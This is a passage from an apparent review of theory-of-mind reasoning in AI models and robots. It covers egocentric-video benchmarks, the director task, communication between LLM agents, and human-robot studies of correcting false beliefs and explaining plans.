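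In one type, the model must work out what the partner thinks the camera wearer knows. In one example, a towel is in one of six closed cabinets. The wearer checks three of them alone and finds nothing, then watches the partner check two. Under the stated rule, the partner assumes the wearer knows a cabinet is empty only if the partner sees the wearer while opening or closing it. The model has to name exactly the cabinets that meet this condition. A robot needs this kind of reasoning to decide what is still worth telling a partner.

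Another type requires a complementary choice. Four identical bottles stand around the home, and the partner has seen two of them. The partner will take the nearer of those two, and the wearer has to choose at the same moment without communicating. Of the two bottles the partner hasn't seen, the wearer should choose the one farthest from the bottle the partner will take. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026) similarly tests language models with Schelling points, which are choices that people converge on without communicating.

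| Model | Average over all 14 types | What the partner thinks the wearer knows | Complementary choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 65.0% | 37.9% | 68.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.8% | 41.4% | 71.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.2% | 27.6% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 36.6% | 27.6% | 57.8% |

On a sample of 70 questions, these models scored between 43% and 71% and people scored 93.6%, but the people were the researchers themselves, who knew how the questions worked. The choice among bottles is a multiple-choice question with the rules for both agents spelled out, although Yin and colleagues class it as action.

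To find out where the errors came from, the researchers repeated 280 of the questions with Astra, replacing the video with a written record of where every object started, where each camera pointed and what each agent did. The record left out what anyone saw or believed, so the model still had to work that out.

| Question for GPT-6 Astra | From images or video | From the written record |
|---|---|---|
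| All 14 types | 61.1% | 87.1% |
| Complementary choice | 65% | 100% |
| What the partner thinks the wearer knows | 45% | 90% |
| What the partner has seen | 60% | 85% |
| Where the partner thinks a moved object is | 25% | 45% |
| Which of two objects the partner means | 50% | 50% |

On the cabinets, Astra got the same five questions wrong from video however many frames it received. The partner never saw the wearer in these questions, but Astra answered as if the partner knew what the wearer had learned. This looks like a higher-level version of the three-year-old's error of confusing one's own knowledge with somebody else's. Astra answered all five correctly from the written record, so it could do the reasoning once it had reliable information about where everyone was and what they were doing. A researcher who had only the video scores might have blamed belief reasoning. The record also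 contained events that the wearer had not seen, so part of the overall gain may come from extra information.

Even with the record, Astra had trouble with uncertainty. In 14 questions, the partner could not tell which of two similar objects had moved, so the right answer was that the partner was unsure. Astra gave that answer only five times. When it had to decide which of two objects the partner was asking for, it made the opposite mistake and answered "unsure" to all 20 questions, although half had a definite answer. A planner that uses possible worlds gets both kinds of question right by construction, if someone has listed the worlds.

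Yin and colleagues also tried having models keep running notes on who had seen what. With notes in ordinary prose, Gemini's average rose from 65.0% to 71.7%, while Astra's fell slightly. If a model wrongly noted early on that the partner could see an object, the error tended to stay in later versions of the notes.

The researchers then set Astra a problem closer to real cooperation. The camera wearer sees two objects go into separate cabinets, but the partner sees only one of them. Each must fetch one object at the same time without talking, and the partner will go to the cabinet it knows about. When asked separate questions about two such videos, Astra correctly located the objects and predicted that the partner would go to a different cabinet in each video. When asked only to plan, it chose the same cabinet both times, which in one video would have sent both agents to the same place. Riemer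 and colleagues describe the same gap between predicting a partner's action and planning around it, and Astra is a much newer model than those they tested. However, this evidence comes from a single pair of videos, and nobody carried out the plans. Yin and colleagues suggest that a question about the partner prompts a model to think about the partner, whereas in ordinary cooperation the model has to recognise for itself that the partner's view matters.

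### The nearest object

Psychologists have long used the director task to study how people use another person's viewpoint. A director asks someone to move "the small candle" on a set of shelves. The smallest candle is in a compartment that the director cannot see into, so the director must mean the next smallest. Juneja and colleagues cite experiments in which adults who knew what their partner could see still relied on their own view when under strain. People, like machines, can therefore know another's perspective and fail to use it.

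*PerspAct* (Patania, Annese et al., 2025) adapted the task for the language model o3-mini, using a household described in text. The model could move, open containers and ask the director questions. One version used ReAct, a prompting method in which the model writes down a thought, acts, reads the result and repeats. In the hardest layouts, the model could see an object that fitted the request, but the director meant another one that the model could not see. In one of these layouts, the version without ReAct picked the wrong object first in all five trials, and the ReAct version did so in three. The two versions' first picks were the same in the other six layouts. A difference of two trials is weak evidence for the paper's claim of a significant improvement.

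In *Who Sees What?*, Annese, Patania and colleagues (2025) then gave the model worked examples from a planner, each pairing an action with the reason for it. The best set of examples reduced the average number of steps only from 3.11 to 2.97, compared with 2.14 for the planner, and first picks did not consistently improve.

Two layouts in that study show how easily a test can overstate an agent's ability. In both, two shirts fit the director's request, so the model should ask which one the director means. When the model stood next to the right shirt, it always took it immediately without asking. When it stood next to the wrong one, it picked wrongly in four of five trials. An agent that always takes the nearest candidate would behave in much the same way, and it would have passed a test with only the first layout. Patania and colleagues add that taking the wrong object can be a sensible shortcut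 when it is the only one in view and the model has no way of knowing about the other.

Annese and colleagues distinguish three skills these layouts require. The model did well when it only had to ignore things the director could not see, but it struggled to imagine things only the director could see and to judge when a question was worth asking.

### Talking about a partner

Agents that can tell each other what they know can duplicate less work and still complete fewer tasks. *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (Dongre and Hakkani-Tür, 2026) tested dialogue between a simulated robot and a simulated humanoid that start in different rooms of a home. Only the humanoid can clean, fill or switch things on, so the two have to divide the work. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet controlling both, silent agents chose the same action in 94% of the steps where both were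 planning, but they completed 71% of the tasks. When they could send messages but each message used up a turn, duplicated actions fell to 1.5% and success fell to 53%. When messages didn't use up a turn, success fell further, to 41%. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large also did worse when they could talk.

The content of the messages helps explain why. The researchers compared every object that an agent mentioned with what each agent had seen. When messages cost a turn, 66% of mentions referred to objects that neither agent had yet seen, some invented and some merely predicted. Only 12% told the partner about something that the sender had seen and the partner had not. They also measured whether senders chose their content to suit the partner:

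$$\text{sensitivity} = \Pr(\text{new to partner} \mid \text{mentioned}) - \Pr(\text{new to partner} \mid \text{seen by sender})$$

Suppose a sender has seen ten objects, four of them new to the partner. If it mentioned objects at random, 40% of its mentions would be new to the partner. If 70% are new, its sensitivity is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. The agents scored −0.09 when sending a message used up a turn and −0.23 when it didn't, so they mentioned objects the partner had already seen more often than random choice would. These models are about two years old, and the count includes only objects that an agent named by their exact simulator label, so it misses many references in ordinary prose. Newer models may invent much less.

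Shaji, Hassan and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Generative Models as Interactive Emergent Representations of Human-Like Collaborative Behavior* that more talk about a partner was not associated with better results in a game. Two language-model agents had to match the colours of four pairs of boxes. One held an axe and the other a pickaxe, so neither had every tool. Other language models then searched the transcripts for signs of collaboration, such as considering the partner's viewpoint or planning around the partner's actions.

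| Model playing both agents | Games completed within 30 minutes | Average time | Partner-directed behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 97.9% | 504 seconds | balanced |
| MiniMax-M2 | 96.3% | 510 seconds | least |
| Qwen3-Coder | 50% | 1,395 seconds | most clarifying questions and planning around the partner |

MiniMax-M2 tended to work alone and often repeated what its partner had already done, yet it nearly always finished. Qwen3-Coder tried to divide the work but forgot which tools and actions it had. A model can evidently finish the game despite duplicating effort, so the game is a weak test of coordination. The labels are also uncertain, because the researchers checked them against only one person's judgements. But the result shows that transcript evidence of a model attending to its partner is a poor predictor of success, at least when the model also has trouble remembering what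 it can do.

### Telling the failures apart

When a robot lets the nurse walk to the wrong room, at least four things may have gone wrong. The robot may have failed to notice that she was away when the cart moved (perception), noticed but forgotten (memory), remembered the whole sequence of events but still concluded that she knew where the cart was (belief reasoning), or known that she was mistaken and said nothing (action).

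Researchers could separate these by repeating the task, each time giving the robot one more piece of information it would otherwise have to work out.

| What the robot receives | Failure this removes |
|---|---|
| Camera images only | none |
| A written report of each event as it happens | perception |
| The full written history at every decision | memory |
| A statement of what the nurse believes | belief reasoning |
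| An instruction about what to tell her | choice of action |

Suppose the robot warns her in 40% of the cases where it should. The rate rises to 65% with written reports, 70% with the full history, 72% when the robot is told what she believes, and 98% when it is told what to say. Its main weaknesses would then be seeing what happened and deciding to speak. Training it on more belief questions would do little good, since even telling it what she believes adds only two percentage points.

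Each existing study covers part of this ladder. Yin and colleagues went straight from images to the full history, so their gain combines perception and memory. Text-only tests begin on the second or third step, so they can overrate a robot that relies on a camera. Juneja and colleagues revealed every private note, which shows that a task is physically possible but removes most of the need to reason about who knows what. Sivakumaran and colleagues came close to the fourth step when they gave their Overcooked agent its partner's real plans. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) addresses the step from choosing an action to carrying it out. In that study, language models controlled several robots, sometimes by commanding the motors and sometimes by giving higher-level instructions.

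Each test case should also come as a matched pair, like the Monday when the nurse watched the cart move and the Tuesday when she did not. A robot that always speaks would score perfectly on Tuesdays, just as o3-mini did when it happened to stand beside the right shirt. The robot should get credit for a pair only if it speaks on Tuesday and stays silent on Monday. Researchers should put any belief questions to a separate copy of the model, or wait until the episode is over, so that they don't prompt the robot to think about the nurse.

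To learn whether belief tests predict coordination, researchers would need scores from many models on tasks chosen without regard to which ones the models fail. They would also need scores on an unrelated test, such as mathematics, because stronger models tend to do better at everything. A belief test is worth having only if it predicts coordination better than a maths test does.

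## Whether people work better with a robot that tracks their beliefs

A delivery robot can save a nurse a walk to room 4 by telling her that her cart is now in room 7, if she believes it. A robot that announced every cart it moved would save her the same walk without tracking her beliefs, so the saved walk alone doesn't show that tracking them helps.

Researchers disagree about how much a robot's belief tracking helps the people who work with it. Some expect people to finish shared tasks faster and with fewer mistakes. People may instead think more highly of such a robot without getting more done. Several studies cannot distinguish these possibilities because the researchers asked for people's opinions of the robot and did not measure the work.

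### A bowl in the wrong cabinet

Shvo, Hari and colleagues (2022) built a system for a Pepper robot that notices a false belief, works out whether it matters and decides what to do about it. The main example in *Proactive Robotic Assistance via Theory of Mind* takes place in a kitchen. Alice puts a bowl in cabinet 1 and leaves. Bob moves it to cabinet 2 and leaves too. Alice comes back and takes a can of soup from cabinet 3. The robot, which has watched all of this, does the following:

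1. It updates its record of what each person believes, using RP-MEP, the planner that turns beliefs into ordinary facts. In that record, Alice still believes that the bowl is in cabinet 1.
2. It infers her goal from a list that includes making soup and making coffee. For each goal, it finds the cheapest plan that includes what she has already done. Taking the soup would be wasted effort if she wanted coffee, so the robot concludes that she is making soup. It expects her to look for the bowl in cabinet 1.
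3. It works out a plan for Alice that would succeed, which is to take the bowl from cabinet 2.
4. It looks for something it can say or do so that it and Alice agree about which of the two plans work.

Write $V(\pi)$ for "plan π achieves Alice's goal", $B_R$ for "the robot believes" and $B_A$ for "Alice believes". The fourth step requires the following for each of the two plans:

$$\big(B_R V(\pi) \wedge B_R B_A V(\pi)\big) \vee \big(B_R \neg V(\pi) \wedge B_R B_A \neg V(\pi)\big)$$

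At first, neither plan meets this condition. Alice thinks that looking in cabinet 1 will work, but the robot knows it won't. The robot knows that looking in cabinet 2 will work, but Alice thinks it won't.

The condition has a loophole, because two agents can also agree that nothing works. The robot could tell Alice that the bowl is not in cabinet 1 and then move it out of cabinet 2. Looking in cabinet 1 would fail, and she would know it. Looking in cabinet 2 would also fail, and she never expected it to work. She and the robot would agree about both plans, and she would have to search the kitchen. Shvo and colleagues close the loophole by requiring at least one plan that both believe will work:

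$$\bigvee_{\pi}\big(B_R V(\pi) \wedge B_R B_A V(\pi)\big)$$

The robot can then either tell Alice where the bowl is or put it back in cabinet 1. Like the pasta planner, it does nothing about false beliefs that don't affect what she is doing.

### What viewers of the films thought

The researchers filmed the robot in three scenes and asked people to rate it. Judging from the published statistics, 39 people rated the belief-tracking robot and 41 rated a version labelled "ToM-Def", where "Def" is presumably short for "deficient".

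One scene was the kitchen, with a bag of crisps instead of the soup because the robot's vision was limited. In another, Alice unplugs her phone to take a call and sits down with her back to the charger. Bob takes the charger away. Alice is still in the room, but the robot concludes that she didn't see this because she was facing away, so it fetches a spare charger from the bedroom. In the last scene, Bob wants to tell Alice about Eve's birthday party without Eve finding out. Eve has said goodbye but is standing just outside, where only the robot can see her, so the robot closes the door.

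Viewers answered four questions on each of four scales. The belief-tracking robot scored higher on every scale in every scene (p < 0.001). The test statistics also give how often a randomly chosen viewer of this robot gave a higher rating than a randomly chosen viewer of the other version, counting ties as half. This share would be 50% if viewers had judged the two versions equally.

| Scale | Charger | Kitchen | Birthday secret |
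|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises what people think | 77% | 81% | 79% |
| Predicts what people think | 73% | 74% | 76% |
| Adapts to what people think | 83% | 82% | 80% |
| Helpful | 80% | 86% | 78% |

These are large differences, but parts of the films were staged. The researchers scripted the robot's arm movements, supplied its voice, paused the recording to put the charger in its hand, and closed the door themselves. In the birthday scene, they gave the robot Bob's goal in advance. The robot's reasoning was real, and each cycle took less than a second.

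The viewers also knew more than Alice did, because they had seen Bob take the charger. They could tell at once that the robot was right, while a person in Alice's position would have only the robot's word until they found out for themselves.

### Help for a simulated person

Shvo and colleagues also tested whether the robot saved effort, using a program to play the person, Bob. In 15 problems, Bob looked for a medical kit that was not where he thought it was. In another 15, he wanted to tell one agent a secret without another overhearing. The tests also included 30 problems drawn from two standard planning problems about moving crates and packages, and the three filmed scenes. When Bob's plan failed, he searched the room he was in, then the nearest room, and so on.

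The measure of helpfulness compares the cost of Bob's plan with and without the robot. In the secret-telling problems, Bob cannot undo his mistake once the wrong agent has heard the secret, so his cost without help and the robot's helpfulness are both infinite. An infinite score means that Bob needed the robot, but it cannot be averaged with the other scores.

In one condition, the robot itself held false beliefs, so it could send Bob to the wrong room and lengthen his search. Beaumaster and Schrater's break-even formula gives the share of tips that must be correct for them to help. Suppose Bob needs 10 steps alone, 4 with a correct tip and 14 with a wrong one. A correct tip saves 6 steps and a wrong one adds 4, so $\ell = -4/6$, and tips shorten his search on average if more than 40% of them are correct.

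The simulated Bob always believes the robot and goes wherever it tells him. The tests therefore measure how much the robot's information helps someone who accepts all of it. In the small problems, the robot took under 1.5 seconds to infer Bob's goal and under 2.5 seconds to choose a response. In the crate and package problems, choosing a response alone took up to five minutes.

### Toys that change places

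A robot may also need to know what a person believes to tell what they want. A year before their work on the playground robot, Hellou, Vinanzi and Cangelosi explored this in *Bayesian Theory of Mind for False Belief Understanding in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023). They adapted an experiment with 18-month-old children. One person, the searcher, puts a toy in a box. A second person moves it to another box, either while the searcher is out of the room or while he watches. The searcher then goes to the first box. If he missed the move, he probably wants the toy, and the robot should point to the other box. If he saw the move, he knows the toy isn't there, so he must want something else.

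The researchers ran a version of Baker and colleagues' Bayesian model on 500 simulated sequences of eight trips to the boxes. When the searcher held a false belief half the time, the model inferred one about half the time. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because the model could still have been wrong about individual cases. The model was less reliable about what the searcher wanted. When he wanted the toy on half of his trips, its estimate was below 40% if the researchers included moments when he was not standing beside a box. They also demonstrated the system on a Pepper robot with two actors, and it responded as intended in both conditions. Nobody outside the team took part, so the experiment shows only that such a robot can be built.

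Angelopoulos, Hellou and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea with 110 people online in *Robot, Did You Read My Mind?* Each participant saw a simulated room with a ball and a teddy bear, and told a virtual robot which toy to tidy away first. Fog then filled the room, and the toys changed places.

The robot's program combines Bayesian inference with hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a large task as a series of smaller ones. Here these are collecting and delivering each toy. The program estimates the value of action $a$ in situation $s$ during sub-task $i$ as

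$$Q(i,s,a) = V(i,s) + C(i,s,a)$$

$V$ is the reward the robot expects from the current sub-task, and $C$ is the reward it expects from the rest of the job. Bonuses steer it towards the toy that the person wants first. The robot also uses her replies to infer whether she has accepted a correction. If it tells her that the toys have moved and she sends it to the other location, it infers that she now knows. If she still tells it to pick up the toy in front of it, it treats her belief as false until she sees which toy it is carrying.

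Each participant met one of four robots.

| What the robot takes into account | What it does |
|---|---|
| Wishes and beliefs | Goes to the chosen place, says that someone has moved the toys, and asks which location the person wants |
| Beliefs only | Says that someone has swapped the toys and tidies away the one it has found |
| Wishes only | Goes to the chosen place and says it is picking up the object the person suggested |
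| Neither | Goes to the other place and says it is picking up the object |

The researchers measured transparency by asking participants how well they understood the robot, how well they could predict it, and whether it behaved as they expected. Both robots that took beliefs into account scored higher than the two that didn't. Also taking wishes into account made no significant difference to transparency or to how well participants thought the robot understood them. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, the most transparent robot did not earn the most trust. Only the robot that used beliefs but not wishes earned significantly more trust than the one that used neither.

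Angelopoulos and colleagues conclude that the robot reduced misunderstandings because participants rated the two belief-tracking robots higher for helping them understand what had changed. They did not report testing whether participants knew where the toys were. The toys had changed places for every participant, and only those two robots mentioned it, so a robot programmed to announce the swap to everybody, with no model of beliefs, might have earned the same ratings. To test whether the robot could also tell when to say nothing, the study would have needed some participants who had seen the swap.

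### When people do not believe the correction

Much of the same team then ran an in-person experiment, *Can You Handle The Truth?* (Hellou, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2025), in which 98 people worked with a Pepper robot on a task with three coloured balls in three boxes. Each participant drew a slip of paper showing an order for the balls. The robot had to work out this order. The participant watched the balls go into the boxes, then left the room to fill in a questionnaire. While they were out, the experimenter swapped two of the balls.

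The participant then asked for the balls in order, and the robot pointed to boxes. If the participant objected because of the outdated belief, one version of the robot explained the mistake and the other went along with it. Of the 50 people who met the correcting robot, only eight accepted the correction. The two groups did not differ in how much they trusted the robot, how warm or competent they found it, or how much they thought it had a mind. When asked whether the robot had taken the participant's initial belief into account, neither group tended to score higher, even slightly.

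How much weight this null result deserves depends on the number of participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations between two groups, a study needs about

$$n \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

people in each. With about 49 per group, the smallest difference it could reliably detect is roughly 0.57. Hellou and colleagues give a figure of 0.25, but that would take about 250 people per group. They could easily have missed a modest gain in trust. However, the differences in the film study correspond to roughly 0.9 to 1.5 standard deviations, and this experiment would almost certainly have detected an effect of that size.

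The correcting robot may have improved the work slightly. The task was designed so that the robot should have ended up with the right order only if the participant accepted the correction. That would mean eight of the 50 people with the correcting robot succeeded, and none of the 48 with the other robot did.

The many refusals are not surprising, because people had watched the balls go into the boxes and could not check when the robot contradicted them. The researchers excluded one participant who opened the boxes. The robot tracked where each person thought the balls were, but not whether that person had any reason to think the robot knew better. The eight who accepted its correction rated it higher for following their instructions, but people who already liked the robot may have been more willing to accept the correction.

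*Enhancing Robot Assistive Behaviour with Reinforcement Learning and Theory of Mind* (Andriella, 2024) reports an exploratory study with 56 people in a real-world setting. Those whose robot inferred their strategy performed better and accepted its help more often than those whose robot did not. The robot used rules of thumb to infer strategies and did not look for false beliefs. The same part of the program also gave the reason for each suggestion, which may partly explain why people accepted help more often.

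In the other study, which Angelopoulos and colleagues summarise, Moritz Buehler and colleagues had people make sushi with a robot that pointed them to the right ingredient when they were mistaken. These people recovered from their mistakes much earlier than people who received no information. However, a hidden human operator controlled the robot, so the study is better evidence that timely help is useful than that a program can provide it.

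### Robots that volunteer information

Matthias Scheutz's laboratory at Tufts University studies this question using the idea of shared mental models, which comes from research on human teams. Team members have a shared mental model when they maintain the same understanding of the goals, the state of the task and what everyone is doing. In earlier work, the group found that teams did better when their robots had such a model.

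In *Towards Genuine Robot Teammates*, Edgar, Aygun and colleagues studied what happens when the robots also take the initiative, expanding on an experiment that Edgar, McWilliams and Scheutz (2023) had reported in brief. A person in a virtual-reality headset looks after a spaceship with two simulated robots. Its power tubes keep breaking down, and any tube not repaired within 90 seconds is lost for good. Only the person can switch a tube off and on, and only a robot can repair it. The person is also kept busy marking rock formations on a map as reports come in.

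Both robots add what they see and say to one shared store, including what they have told the person and when. If one robot told her about a broken tube 15 seconds ago, the other does not repeat it. If the report is 35 seconds old, or the tube is about to fail, the second robot tells her again. From this simple record, the robots assume that she knows whatever they told her recently.

Each participant worked with three versions of the robots, in random order. Reactive robots gave information only when asked. Active robots reported damage without being asked. Proactive robots also offered to make the repair and reminded the person if she forgot to switch the tube off. The table gives average results for 23 people.

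| Measure | Reactive | Active | Proactive | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tubes repaired | 21.4% | 25.3% | 36.0% | proactive better than reactive |
| Average repair time | 183 s | 178 s | 162 s | proactive better than both others |
| Increase in pupil size | 6.7% | 1.8% | 1.6% | reactive higher than both others |
| Workload, as reported | 4.36 | 4.57 | 4.22 | none |
| Awareness of the situation, as reported | 4.89 | 4.84 | 4.85 | none |

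Reporting damage did not significantly improve repairs, but reporting it and offering to fix it did. A nurse may similarly gain more from a robot that offers to fetch her cart than from one that tells her where it is. Repair time adds little information beyond the first measure, because the researchers counted every unrepaired tube as taking 200 seconds.

The workload results conflict. Pupils widen with mental effort, and by that measure the active and proactive robots made the work easier, but participants reported no difference. Edgar and colleagues suggest that people cannot compare their own effort accurately after three demanding rounds. The pupil result is also less certain than its p-value (below 0.0001) would normally imply, because the test appears to have treated readings from the same person as independent. Only 15 people had complete data, but the test statistics correspond to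 about 900 readings, or 20 per person in each round.

The researchers had worried that people would pay less attention to the ship if the robots took the initiative. They found no sign of this, though the study was small and could have missed a modest decline in attention.

All three versions used the shared store, so the experiment shows the value of taking the initiative but does not test belief tracking. Edgar and colleagues suggest repeating it with robots that lack a shared model. That would still mix the benefit of tracking the person's beliefs with the benefit of coordination between robots, because the robots use the store mainly to pool what they have seen and to avoid patrolling the same wing. A cleaner test would remove only the record of what the person has heard.

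### What a decisive study would compare

None of the experiments by Angelopoulos, Hellou and Edgar included a robot that announces every change to everyone. Such a robot needs no model of beliefs, so tracking beliefs is worthwhile only if it works better than announcing everything.

Suppose a robot moves a nurse's things 20 times during a shift, and she misses ten of the moves. Each missed move she isn't told about sends her on a wrong trip that takes 40 seconds, and each announcement takes 4 seconds of her attention. She loses 400 seconds if the robot is silent, 80 if it announces every move, and 40 if it tracks her beliefs perfectly and announces only the moves she missed. If it wrongly assumes once that she saw a move, she loses 76 seconds. If it does so twice, she loses 112, more than if it had announced everything. But if the robot moves 200 things and only the same ten matter to her,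 announcing every move takes 800 seconds. Belief tracking should therefore help most in a busy building.

A decisive study would put people in a mock ward with many moving objects and let them see some of the moves. Each person would work with one of four robots:

- one that says nothing
- one that announces every move
- one that speaks only about relevant moves that the person missed
- one that speaks as often as the third robot, but about randomly chosen moves

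Researchers would count wrong trips and completed jobs, and would give participants a second task, such as listening for alarms, to measure how much interruptions disrupt them. Participants should be able to check the robot's first few statements so they have reason to believe the later ones. Some of the robots should also make mistakes. Rossi, Andriella and colleagues used a similar design in a field study with 123 people, varying whether the robot had a theory of mind and whether it made errors.

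## Choosing whether to explain, inform, ask or act as expected

Once a robot has decided to speak, what it should say depends on what the listener already knows. If a porter thinks the lift is broken, the robot can explain its odd route by saying "The lift is working again", but this would be no news to a porter who rode in the lift that morning.

### One wet floor, two explanations

*Towards the Role of Theory of Mind in Explanation* (Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith, 2020) gives an example with three housemates. While Tom is away, Mary and Bob find a hole in the roof. It rains the night Tom comes home. Bob sleeps in a room without windows and doesn't notice the rain. Tom notices it but doesn't know about the hole. In the morning the floor is wet, so Mary tells Bob that it rained and tells Tom about the hole. If she swapped the two explanations, neither man would learn anything.

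Write $[\alpha]_i\varphi$ for "φ is true once agent $i$ has revised its beliefs to take in α". Then α explains β to agent $i$ when

$$[\alpha]_i\,(B_i\beta \wedge \neg B_i\bot)$$

Here $B_i$ means "agent $i$ believes" and ⊥ is a contradiction. After hearing α, the listener has to believe β without holding contradictory beliefs. Bob already believes there is a hole and knows that rain and a hole together make the floor wet, so telling him "it rained" is enough.

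An older definition in logic allowed only explanations consistent with what the listener already believed. Under it, nobody could explain why room 4 is empty to a nurse who is certain that her cart is there. Shvo and colleagues' definition allows the listener to give up old beliefs, so "the robot moved it" can count as an explanation.

Mary decides what to say based on what she believes about Bob, and she may be wrong. If she forgets that he was with her when she found the hole, she tells him about both the rain and the hole, which is more than he needs. If she mixes him up with Tom, she mentions only the hole and he is still puzzled. If she thinks he already knows that the floor is wet, she says nothing. The first mistake wastes a few seconds, while the other two leave Bob without an explanation. A robot that isn't sure what its listener knows can therefore mention both the rain and the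 hole, as Mary would if both men were in the room.

### The smallest correction that makes a plan look right

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University applied the idea to robots that have to justify their plans. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) introduced model reconciliation, in which the robot has a model $\mathcal{M}^R$ of its task: the facts, the goal, and what each action requires, changes and costs. The person has her own model of the task, $\mathcal{M}^H$, which may be wrong. The robot's plan $\pi^*$ has the lowest cost in its own model. If another plan has a lower cost in her model, she will wonder why the robot chose $\pi^*$.

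The robot then looks for the smallest set of corrections $\mathcal{E}$ that turns her picture into one, $\widehat{\mathcal{M}}$, where its plan is the best available:

$$C(\pi^*, \widehat{\mathcal{M}}) = C^*_{\widehat{\mathcal{M}}}$$

$C$ is the cost of a plan in a given model, and $C^*$ is the cost of the cheapest plan there.

For example, Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm, may topple if it drives with its arm out and its torso raised. To move a block, it picks the block up, tucks in its arm, drives and puts the block down. Someone who thinks it can drive off without tucking its arm will see that step as unnecessary. She doesn't know three facts: driving requires a tucked arm, driving requires a lowered torso, and tucking the arm also lowers the torso. The robot needs to tell her only that driving requires a tucked arm. Once she knows this, the four-step plan is the shortest she can think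 of.

A minimal explanation can stop working later. Suppose the nurse learns from someone else that driving requires a lowered torso. She still doesn't know that tucking lowers it, so she expects a separate step and the plan looks wrong again. If the robot had also told her that tucking lowers the torso, its explanation would have stayed valid whatever else she learned about Fetch. Chakraborti and colleagues call such an explanation monotonic. The extra sentence is probably worth including if the robot will work with the same nurse for months.

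The method assumes that the robot knows exactly how the person understands the situation and that she can work out the best plan as well as the robot can.

### Explaining a route or taking the expected one

The robot can avoid explaining by doing what the person expects, if that is possible and not too expensive. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, put both options into one calculation. Among the plans that would look best to the person after some set of corrections, the robot chooses the plan and corrections that minimise

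$$|\mathcal{E}| + \alpha\,\big(C(\pi, \mathcal{M}^R) - C^*_{\mathcal{M}^R}\big)$$

$|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of corrections, and the bracketed term is how much more the plan costs than the robot's best one. A high α makes the robot explain more, and α = 0 makes it choose the plan that needs the fewest corrections.

Suppose a delivery robot's best route to the pharmacy, through the service lift and a back corridor, has a cost of 7. The porter in charge thinks the lift is broken and the corridor is closed, so he may stop the robot unless it tells him that the lift works and the corridor is open. The route he expects has a cost of 12 and needs no explanation. If explaining each fact adds $a$ to the cost, the best route's total is $7 + 2a$. Explaining is therefore better when $7 + 2a < 12$, or $a < 2.5$. Since $a = 1/\alpha$ in the formula, this means $\alpha > 0.4$.

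A compromise may be better than both. Suppose another route uses the lift but not the corridor, costs 9 and needs one fact.

| Price of explaining a fact | Lift and corridor, two facts | Lift only, one fact | Expected route, no facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **9** | 10 | 12 |
| 2.5 | 12 | **11.5** | 12 |
| 4 | 15 | 13 | **12** |

The compromise is cheapest when $a$ is between 2 and 3.

The calculation covers one trip. If the robot goes to the pharmacy ten times and the porter remembers what it told him, ten trips by the best route total $70 + 2a$, against 120 without explaining, so explaining is better for any $a$ below 25. The formula also leaves out what the porter gains from the explanation. If the robot keeps to the main corridor to avoid explaining, he still believes that the lift is broken and goes on taking the stairs.

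In the group's example, a robot is in a collapsed building and its supervisor outside has an old map. The path she expects it to take is blocked. The robot can take the quickest way if it reports the blockage and two new openings, or it can report only the blockage and clear some rubble on another path, which takes more work. Even the least surprising plan requires some explanation, because the expected one is impossible. In a set of such problems, the robot's best plans had an average plan cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections, compromise plans averaged 8.5 and needed one, and plans that matched the supervisor's map averaged 16 and needed none. These averages are only roughly comparable because they come from different numbers of cases.

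The search is slow because the robot must solve a new planning problem for every correction it considers. On one problem with a bartending robot, the planner took 19 seconds when the two models differed in two places, 164 seconds when they differed in seven, and more than an hour and a half when they differed in ten.

A robot can explain something through its actions, without words. *Expectation-Aware Planning* (2019) includes explanations as steps in the plan, alongside physical actions, and lets physical actions change what the person believes too. For example, a robot that rides the service lift while the porter watches shows him that the lift works. The cube planner from Toulouse relied on the same effect when its robot saved a yellow cube to place in front of its partner.

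### When the person acts too

In model reconciliation the person mostly watches, but *Adaptation and Communication in Human-Robot Teaming* (Zhang and Williams, 2023) covers planning with a person who does half the work and may act on a mistaken idea of which plans are possible. In its example, a robot fetches a mug or a glass while a person gets coffee or orange juice. Coffee has to go in the mug and juice in the glass, but the person thinks any combination will do.

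Their planner uses plausibility models, in which each agent ranks the possible worlds by plausibility. Its conditional doxastic logic can also express what an agent would believe on learning something new. The formula $B_a^{\psi}\varphi$ means that φ holds in the worlds that $a$ finds most plausible among those where ψ holds. Each world contains a set of rules about which plans work, whereas worlds in earlier planners contained physical facts. The robot's model of the drinks task has one world with the mug-and-coffee rule and one without it, and the person finds the one without it more plausible.

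The robot has several ways to deal with this:

- It can explain the rule. This rules out the world without it, and the person falls back on the other one.
- It can announce an intention, such as "let's have coffee". Coffee becomes part of the plan in both worlds, so the task succeeds even though she still doesn't know the rule.
- It can ask what she intends to drink, if it doesn't know.
- It can wait until she has taken a drink and then fetch the right container.

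The robot chooses using Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations and spends most of its time on the promising ones. It looks three physical actions ahead. A continuation is worth 1 if the task has succeeded or can still succeed, and 0 if it has failed. To discourage unnecessary talking, the robot multiplies this value by 0.9 for each explanation or question and by 0.85 for each announced intention. It predicts the person's next move from her own perspective, assuming that she picks one of the actions that look best to her. When an action could have several outcomes, the robot uses the value of the worst one.

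If the person is free to go first, waiting is worth 1, since the robot can match whatever she takes. If the task requires the container first, waiting makes no progress. Fetching the mug silently is risky because she may then take the juice. Explaining the rule is worth 0.9 and announcing coffee 0.85, so the robot explains. With the two penalties swapped, it would announce coffee, and she would not learn the rule. Zhang and Williams set these numbers by hand and note that they may need changing for other uses.

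An action that the person would think impossible scores 0, so the robot explains such an action before taking it.

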